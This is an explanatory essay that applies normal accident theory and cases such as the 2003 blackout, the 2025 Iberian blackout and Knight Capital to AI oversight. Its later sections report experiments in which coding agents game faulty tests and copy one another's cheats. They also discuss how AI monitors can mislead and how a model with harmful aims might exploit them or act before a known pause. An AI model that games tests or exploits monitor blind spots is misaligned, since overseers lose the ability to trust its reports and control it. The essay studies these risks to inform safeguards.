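If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled plants should have more accidents than simpler, more loosely coupled ones. Very few people had tested this when Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, published *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Wolf first had to find a way to measure complexity and coupling. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* says that Wolf's early work with a colleague did this effectively and supported the theory, though Perrow was not a neutral judge of his own theory.

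Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf measured reliability by how often a refinery accidentally released hazardous substances, and found that reliability was related to the refinery's available resources. If there were no real relationship, a result that strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred studies. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry of a process.

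This is useful evidence about money but weak evidence for Perrow's theory, which covers only accidents caused by baffling interactions. A leak from a corroded pipe also counts as a release. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries in those years, found the relationship while controlling for complexity and coupling. Resources therefore seem to matter independently of complexity and coupling, as they would if underfunded plants had more ordinary breakdowns.

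Accident data from the wider chemical industry are no more decisive. After the United States introduced new rules on process safety, accidents fell less than expected. Most practitioners blamed companies for not adopting effective management systems. A supporter of Perrow could say that the plants were too complex for better management to help much, but *Accidents, Normal* itself blames rising accidents in petrochemical plants on inexperienced and badly paid contractors. National totals cannot separate these explanations because they don't identify which accidents began with an interaction that nobody had anticipated.

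### What the critics left standing

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has badly defined main terms, and is wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow largely concedes the point about coverage. In *Accidents, Normal*, he accepts that the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

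The definitions are hard to apply consistently. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much in the way Perrow had outlined, but Perrow, who invented the category, had taken a different view of the accident. If they disagree about one of the most famous accidents in history, it is hard to see how anyone could count the cases reliably. In 1981 Perrow also forecast about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. Nobody can check that forecast without first deciding what a near accident is.

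*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers two accidents in Norway that show where Perrow's theory helps and where it doesn't. At Åsta in 2000, two trains collided on a single track. The line had no system to brake a train that passed a red signal, and traffic controllers had no reliable way to call the drivers. The danger was easy to understand, and people had warned of it. SINTEF found it difficult to call this a system accident, since the railway had too few safeguards rather than too many. Perrow's warning about added safety devices would have been bad advice there.

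Perrow's theory fits the 2004 gas blow-out at the Snorre A oil platform much better. The crew had to pump heavy drilling mud into the well to regain control of it. The pumps needed the platform's main power supply, which was off because a spark could have ignited the gas in the sea below. The same risk prevented a ship from delivering more mud. The people who planned the work had not considered it particularly complex or dangerous.

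SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling can change quickly, whereas Perrow treated them as fairly fixed. The psychologist Karl Weick had made a similar argument about the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, where a crowded airport, poor visibility and misunderstandings made the system harder to control than usual. An assessment that an AI system is loosely coupled may therefore hold only while nothing is going wrong.

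Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agrees with much of Perrow's diagnosis. But in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, she and her colleagues call his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what people can do in complex systems. The trade magazine Control reported her view that accidents increasingly happen without any part failing. Each part does what its designers specified, and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Adding backup parts does not prevent such accidents, so Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a problem of control rather than failure.

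In practice, an analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process, which commands go out and what information comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm, for example by coming too late or stopping too soon, and what could lead a sensible controller to give it. At Three Mile Island, one harmful command was to reduce the emergency water while the core was losing coolant. The operators gave it because they inferred the amount of water in the core from a tank level and the position of a valve from a lamp. An analyst could have found both weaknesses on paper before the accident, without predicting which parts would break.

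With Leveson's approach, the analyst still has to think of the right questions, and a diagram cannot prove that nothing is missing. But the approach gives people something to do, while Perrow's theory mostly helps them identify which systems to worry about. Complexity and coupling, his two properties, are still useful for that. People can assess complexity by looking for indirect information and shared connections, and coupling by checking how many minutes they would have to act. If a system scores high on both, that is a reason to examine it more closely and pay for more slack, but it doesn't mean disaster is certain.

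### From reactors to AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating "normal AI accidents". Bianchi and colleagues cite the paper for the concern that companies racing to release products will overlook testing. They add two properties to Perrow's pair, availability and incompleteness. Availability matters because a reactor is hard to obtain, but many people can run an AI model, so an accident could start in many places around the world. Incompleteness means that AI systems go into use when they work well enough on a test, and they may do badly on material unlike their training data.

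One of their examples is translation software. Older systems worked in separate steps, such as labelling the parts of speech and then choosing the words, and developers could check the result of each step before it affected the next. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, without those checkpoints. The newer systems translate better, so here greater capability came with fewer places to look for errors.

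This evidence is not enough to support Bianchi and colleagues' claim that a normal accident in AI is only a matter of time. They place AI on Perrow's chart by judgement, without measuring its complexity or coupling, and, like Perrow, they give no accident rate.

Carlucci and colleagues' diagram of a coding agent inside an AI company is closer to Leveson's approach because it shows particular weaknesses. For example, the risk score may reach reviewers too late, which a company can fix by making reviewers wait for it. Knowing only that the company is complex and tightly coupled would not have led anyone to that fix.

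### Accurate readings of the wrong thing

At Three Mile Island, the operators needed to know whether the valve was shut and whether water covered the core. The lamp correctly showed that the valve had lost power, and the gauge correctly showed a high level in the pressuriser. For years, these readings had matched the state of the valve and the core closely enough that nobody had to distinguish them. They failed to match only during the accident, when the valve stayed open without power and the pressuriser level was high even though water no longer covered the core.

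A monitor for an AI system can also be accurate about the wrong thing. A log may record that a company has withdrawn an agent's access to a server when it shows only that someone sent the command. A program that checks whether an agent's code passes its tests can be correct every time and still provide no information about harm the tests do not cover. Measuring such a monitor's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the monitor makes no errors about what it measures.

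As AI grows more capable, overseers will probably depend more on indirect measures. A reviewer who can no longer read and understand all of an agent's code has to rely on test results, risk scores and summaries. A model that intends harm might look for cases where these are misleading.

More instruments help only if people take conflicting readings seriously. The operators saw low pressure in the reactor and a high level in the pressuriser, a combination that one experienced manager said he had never seen before. Together, those readings pointed to a leak. Later that day, the operators attributed a sudden jump in pressure to a faulty instrument, a fair guess given that several instruments were faulty. A direct check of the relief valve's position would have revealed the leak in the first minute. The equivalent check for the agent whose access has supposedly ended is to test whether it can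 still reach the server.

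## The 2003 North American blackout: sudden collapse after a silent alarm failure

On 14 August 2003, the operators of the power grid in northern Ohio received no alarms, whereas those at Three Mile Island had received about 100 within minutes and could not use them. The grid operators' alarm software had stalled without alerting them, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. By 16:13, a blackout had spread across an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people.

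The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

### An afternoon without alarms

At 13:31 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost a large generating unit on Lake Erie and had to import more electricity. At about 14:14 the alarm program in its control room stalled while processing an alarm. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly correct data, so an operator who searched screen by screen could have found the faults that followed. But nobody had a reason to search, because FirstEnergy had no alarm to signal that the program had failed.

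FirstEnergy had a backup computer. When the main one failed at 14:41, its programs moved across automatically, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. The backup protected against a broken machine but not against a software fault that moved across with the programs.

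The failures triggered an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main machine by 15:08. Diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

Meanwhile, the grid was weakening. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines disconnected after touching overgrown trees beneath them. None was above its emergency limit, and the first was carrying only 44% of its limit.

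Staff at a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. AEP's staff then dismissed their own correct reading as a "fluke". An operator at a nuclear plant also called three times about disturbances. It was 15:42 before a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

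The operators did not realize until around 15:45 that they had lost any lines. By then, lines had been failing for about 40 minutes and the alarms had been silent for almost an hour and a half.

A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check, but its software for estimating the state of the grid was down for nearly four hours, for reasons unrelated to the alarm failure. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix an error and forgot to switch them back on before going to lunch. When colleagues restarted them, the software still failed because it was missing data about a line elsewhere in Ohio.

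These two safeguards failed independently, but that did not help much because neither was very reliable. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the coordinator considered its own software unfinished. If two monitors are each out of order 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be out of order for about 22 hours a year, which may be tolerable if somebody knows when those hours are.

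An AI company likewise can't tell from a quiet monitor whether its agents are behaving well or the monitor has stopped working. The company could send a harmless test case through the monitor every few minutes and check that an alert reaches a person. A status light showing that the program is running would not have helped in Ohio.

At 15:45, FirstEnergy still had about 20 minutes to prevent the wider blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 would have been enough. That was about an eighth of the demand on FirstEnergy's system and a fortieth of the demand in the area that the blackout eventually affected. The utility had no equipment to cut demand automatically, and its operators did not try to cut it manually. They had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator, and at 15:56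 they still thought the main trouble was on a neighbouring utility's system.

### Seven minutes

At 16:05:57 a protective relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although the line had not touched a tree and had no fault. Protective relays disconnect a line when their measurements suggest a short circuit. This one had detected low voltage and very high current, which are signs of a short circuit but also occur when a line is badly overloaded. Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines disconnected in the same way.

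By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, most of them in the last few minutes. The investigators concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade after the Sammis-Star line disconnected.

The relays had worked as their settings required. Each protected its own line from a possible fault, but each disconnection put more load on the rest of the grid. The investigators thought that without the relays, an overloaded line might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something, which might have given people time to cut demand. One line in Ohio had carried between 160% and 180% of its normal load for about 20 minutes.

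### Why the weakening was gradual and the collapse was not

When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. Early in the afternoon, those lines had enough spare capacity to carry it. The loss of the second line pushed the third from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and each later loss left less spare capacity for the next. Most customers noticed nothing, because a grid delivers the same electricity even when it has almost no spare capacity.

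Engineers measure that room with a requirement that the grid be able to survive the loss of any one further component. According to the investigators' model, northern Ohio met this requirement until 15:05 and then failed it for the hour before the cascade. FirstEnergy had software that could run this check, but nobody used it. The collapse was therefore sudden but foreseeable, like that of the overloaded review queue.

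A simple model shows why losing a little margin can matter so much. Suppose each failure causes R more failures on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after, and so on, for an expected total of 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1−R) when R is below 1.

If R is 0.5, the expected total is 2 failures. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the average cascade, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. At 1 the expected total is infinite, and above 1 a cascade may continue until no parts are left to fail. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) likewise describes the critical point as the point where each failing element causes one other to fail on average.

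Past experience is a poor guide to which side of that point a system is on. If R is 1.1 and each failure sets off others independently, about five out of six initial failures still die out. Operators might be reassured after seeing four small failures in a row die out, but this would happen almost half the time even in a system capable of a runaway cascade.

In 2003, R rose as lines failed and others took on their load, and fell when the disturbance reached areas with spare capacity. Dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed the power swings. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept power because it had enough generation of its own. Separation protected a region only if it could meet its own demand. Because connections spread the failure in some places and absorbed it in others, the number of connections would have been a poor measure of the danger.

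### When two networks depend on each other

With the 1/(1−R) formula, damage rises steeply near the critical point but does not jump. Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, found that damage does jump in a model of two networks that need each other to function, as when power stations need control computers and the computers need electricity.

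The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other. When nodes in the first network fail, the nodes that depend on them in the second fail too. Those failures cut off more of the second network, which disables more of the first, and the cycle repeats until nothing further fails.

A short calculation shows the difference. Let k be the average number of links per node in a randomly connected network, and let S be the share of nodes that remain connected in one large working piece. The chance that none of a node's links reaches that piece is e^(−kS), so for a single network S = 1 − e^(−kS). If every node also depends on a partner in a second network of the same kind, both the node and its partner must be connected, so S = (1 − e^(−kS))².

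| Average links per node | Share still working, single network | Share still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 94% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 88% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0% |

A pair of interdependent networks collapses when the average number of links per node falls to about 2.45, while a single network keeps a large working piece until the average falls to 1. As the average drops from 2.5 to 2.4, the single network's working piece shrinks by only one percentage point, but the pair fails completely. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that wide variation in the number of links per node makes random failures less harmful in a single network but more harmful in interdependent ones.

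Real systems are not wired at random, they carry loads, and they rarely depend on each other completely, so the figure of 2.45 does not apply to a power grid or an AI company. Even in such systems, though, mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into an abrupt one when no component has become less reliable. An AI company would create this kind of dependence if its agents maintained the monitoring software and could not deploy a repair until that software approved it.

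### Spain and Portugal, 2025: no time to act

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m., cutting off more than 50 million people. Unlike in 2003, the operators had working alarms. In the previous half hour they had successfully dealt with two episodes in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the network.

The cause was excessive voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, which moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, a generator disconnects to protect itself and stops absorbing, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

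| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The first and last rows are only 24 seconds apart. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand. About 58% of the equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the swings had made the voltage too low. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the steps they took to calm the swings had also raised the voltage.

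Automatic emergency plans then cut off customers as designed, but this did not stop the collapse. Engineers had written the plans mainly for a shortage of generation, in which reducing demand restores the balance. The plans would have passed a test against their specification right up to the blackout, because the fault was in the specification itself, which covered the wrong kind of emergency.

The Iberian blackout confirms that when protective devices disconnect equipment one piece at a time, they can bring down a grid much faster than people can respond. It also limits what anyone should conclude from Ohio, where a working alarm at 14:14 would have given FirstEnergy's operators well over an hour and might have let them save the grid. In Spain, a perfect alarm at the first disconnection would have given operators less than half a minute. That was too little time for better visibility to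 help, so the expert panel recommends automatic voltage control and a wider safety margin.

Spanish rules allowed the country's 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. People could have found this lack of margin on paper. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind, but according to Power Magazine, the panel found that its root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

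### Whether AI agents set one another off

Blackouts are a useful comparison for AI only if one agent's failure makes another agent more likely to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on cheating. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed, and told them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

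The experiments covered 20,111 agents (counting each model session once per round) and six commercial models, though most used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the first team experiment, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Because every agent had read that sentence, this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade.

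In other experiments, cheating did spread between agents. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and Vaid varied how many cheats the record showed as accepted. Showing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This is strong evidence that agents influence each other, because the records differed only in what the teammates had done.

Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The reviewer was almost perfect by the usual measure, yet the record still showed other agents a method that worked, and the "rejected" label deterred only some of them.

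Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% copied it despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

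Vaid's experiment is the largest and the most like a power grid. It used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

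The planted cheater does not account for all of this. In a network with 191 agents free to choose, 11% is about 21 agents, and only six could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most of the early cheating must have had another source. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did with an empty record. This suggests that agents were influenced by one another's honest failures as well as by cheating. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether cheating spreads at all depends heavily on the task.

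These figures don't give a value for R, since an agent could have several cheating neighbours and could cheat in more than one round. Every task was a programming problem that honest agents could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we don't know how often a cheat would start and spread in a company's ordinary work. But a shared file was clearly enough to couple the agents in Perrow's sense.

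### Coupling without capability

GPT-5.6 Luna was equally capable alone and in a team, so the shared record made the difference. Likewise, Ohio's power lines were no more advanced at four o'clock than at noon, but they had less room to absorb a failure. A company could make its failures more sudden without changing its model, by giving a thousand separate copies a shared memory. If it adopted a much stronger model but kept the copies apart, a failure in one would have fewer ways to reach the others.

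The differences between models also don't suggest that more capable agents are more easily led by their neighbours. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026, and from 17% to 58% in the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

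This evidence supports the claim that failure becomes more sudden as coupling grows, but not the claim that it does so as capability grows. Coupling and capability may still rise together in practice, because companies have more reason to run large teams of agents that build on one another's work when the agents do this well.

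## Knight Capital and the 2010 Flash Crash: failures faster than people

Unlike a power grid, a stock exchange can stop everything for fifteen minutes and then carry on. Exchanges rely on these pauses because computers now trade much faster than people can follow. Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such pause when its software malfunctioned in 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

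Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

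The code was part of a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter stopped the router once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Knight left the old code on its servers and did not test whether that code still worked.

In 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace the old code and reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

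Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept trading after it had filled its 212 customer orders because it had no counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

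Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The staff's monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and in heavy trading it fell behind and showed wrong figures. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit within the first second.

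Knight's engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code too, so more orders triggered it and the problem got worse. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step, and in a slow system a wrong guess does little harm, but Knight was losing about $10 million a minute.

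A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have detected 212 going in and millions coming out, and could have cut the connection even if no engineer understood the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but it had none for the router and no procedure for halting it.

Knight had missed this gap in its own reviews. Compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the accident, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that problem but did not look for others like it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

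The old code was simple, but it did so much damage because it was fast and had direct access to the market. Speed was the only quality it needed among those that Amodei counts as capability.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then recovered within minutes. Most shares fell by less than 10% after 2:40, but a few traded for as little as one cent.

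The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, investigated together. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of their report, describes heavy selling of the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One seller sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. Investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in all, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest.

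By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy a popular fund that follows the same index as the E-Mini had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. The E-Mini had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). The safeguard is meant to interrupt a cascade. Many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of those sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next, much as each failed power line in Ohio overloaded others.

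The contract reached its lowest price of the day just as the pause began. In Senate testimony for the exchange, Duffy (2010) reported that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash. If it helped, it did so by letting buy orders accumulate while further sales could not push the price down. The timing is good evidence that it helped, though the selling might have run out around then anyway.

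The stock exchanges had a halt of their own, but it was not triggered. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by just under that. A slightly deeper fall would not have triggered it either, because the rules did not allow a halt at the 10% level after 2:30 p.m.

### Fifteen minutes for everyone

The exchanges changed these rules in 2012. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes the old and new versions.

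| | Rules in force in May 2010 | Rules since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls that stop trading | 10%, 20% and 30% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Index used | Dow Jones (30 companies) | S&P 500 (500 companies) |
| Length of a halt at the lowest level | 30 minutes or an hour | 15 minutes |
| Latest time for a halt at that level | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |

Regulators also introduced short pauses for individual shares whose prices move too fast.

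The industry had spent decades choosing the thresholds. After the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day, exchanges set the first thresholds at about 12% and 19%. By 1997 the thresholds were much lower, and that October a fall of about 7% triggered an early market close. The industry thought this unnecessary and raised the thresholds, which turned out to be too high in 2010.

The new rules had their first real test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, once within about a second of the opening. Each time, the exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Price swings then settled to roughly the level of the surrounding weeks, which were turbulent. The market still closed 5% to 12% lower on all four days.

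CME staff halted futures trading by hand on these occasions. They were already on a conference call with the stock exchanges, waiting for the announcement, but still took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. So even people who know exactly what to do and when are slow by the standards of automated trading.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but its members were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study of the same halts, found mixed effects. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Since the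 falls followed real and alarming news, these findings are better evidence of how halts affect frightened investors than of how they affect runaway software.

### The rush before a halt

The prospect of a halt can also make people sell sooner. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market is down 7% has a reason to sell at 6%, and if many investors do this, they cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

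*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a halt. In the model, prices swing much more as they approach the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. The halt could leave investors better or worse off overall. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) examines two halts in January 2016. That year, members of an SEC advisory committee cited signs that selling in China had intensified near the 7% limit, and wanted the American trigger moved back to about 10%.

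The working group found no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% triggers in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. But a few days of data are not enough to rule out the effect, and prices can swing more near a trigger without reaching it. The effect may also be strongest at 20%, where trading ends for the day and investors have the most reason to sell early. The American market has not fallen that far under the current rules.

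A fixed limit on an AI agent could have a similar effect. A model with harmful aims that knows when software will pause it has a reason to do what it can before then. The company should therefore set the limit low enough that the damage an agent could do without reaching it would be tolerable.

### When damage outruns diagnosis

The damage from a fault like Knight's equals the number of actions per minute, times the average damage per action, times the minutes until somebody stops it. Better training may help people stop it somewhat sooner, but a new machine can multiply the actions per minute by ten or a hundred.

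Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's customer records, and a fault develops that makes one in ten of its actions corrupt a record. People need 30 minutes to notice the fault, diagnose it and stop the agent. Alternatively, software could pause the agent after every 200 actions until a person has checked them.

| Actions per minute | Records corrupted before people stop the agent | Records corrupted with a pause after 200 actions |
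|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 | 600 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 20 |

People take the same time to respond in every row, but at 2,000 actions a minute, the agent corrupts 6,000 records before they intervene. The pause limits the damage to 20 records at any speed because it depends on the number of actions rather than the time elapsed.

Human review can also lose all its value. If the company has only 300 records, the faulty agent needs 3,000 actions to corrupt them all. At 50 actions a minute this takes an hour, so people who respond in 30 minutes save half the records. At 75 a minute they save a quarter, and at 100 or more they save none. The decline is steep but gradual, and a manager who knows how long people take to respond can calculate in advance the agent speed at which they would save nothing. Human review therefore need not fail suddenly or unexpectedly as agents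 get faster, although a company that replaces an agent with one ten times as fast could go from saving most of its records to saving none.

The faster an agent acts, the larger the share of its time it spends paused for human review. If it stops after every 200 actions and a person needs ten minutes to check them, an agent that acts twice a minute works about 90% of the time. An agent that acts 2,000 times a minute works for six seconds and then waits ten minutes, so it is idle 99% of the time and the company loses nearly all the benefit of its speed.

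A pause that operates only when something looks wrong, such as one triggered by the comparison of orders that Knight lacked, is much less disruptive. But someone has to define "wrong" in advance. The old stock-market halt did not operate in 2010 because its designers had expected a deeper crash, earlier in the day.

### Waiting before AI improves AI

Some proposals for AI pause a model while it is working. Bianchi and colleagues suggested a confirmation screen, which makes the software wait for a person, as does the research assistant that stops at a flagged command. Dario Amodei wants more time between one model and the next.

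In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. It instead proposes a five-part law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance.

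The limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on the proposal, puts the suggested wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research that would make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

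A trading halt begins only when prices fall far enough, whereas this wait would apply to every much more capable model, even if nothing seemed wrong with it. If every model had to wait before helping with the next, a company could repeat the cycle at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however fast its models worked. The wait would not help with a fault that does its damage in minutes, because it would not slow an agent already at work.

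Extra time also doesn't help unless people use it. Knight had almost an hour and a half and 97 emails to work with, but didn't catch its error before trading began. If testers cannot find a model's dangerous abilities or bad aims in 90 days, or cannot extend the wait when they do, the company will only have delayed the problem.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, objects to government limits of this kind. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming a panic (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain (*AI leaders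 beg*).

Sacks is right that companies can slow down voluntarily, and Anthropic has done so. Besides the 14-day wait, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. But Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that waits alone may lose its lead, which is probably one reason Anthropic's wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

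Stock markets avoid this problem by stopping everyone at once. After the Flash Crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses in all markets, and in March 2020 shares, options and futures all stopped almost simultaneously. An American law could bind every leading American AI company in the same way, but not Chinese ones. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not wait and nothing else changed, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead.

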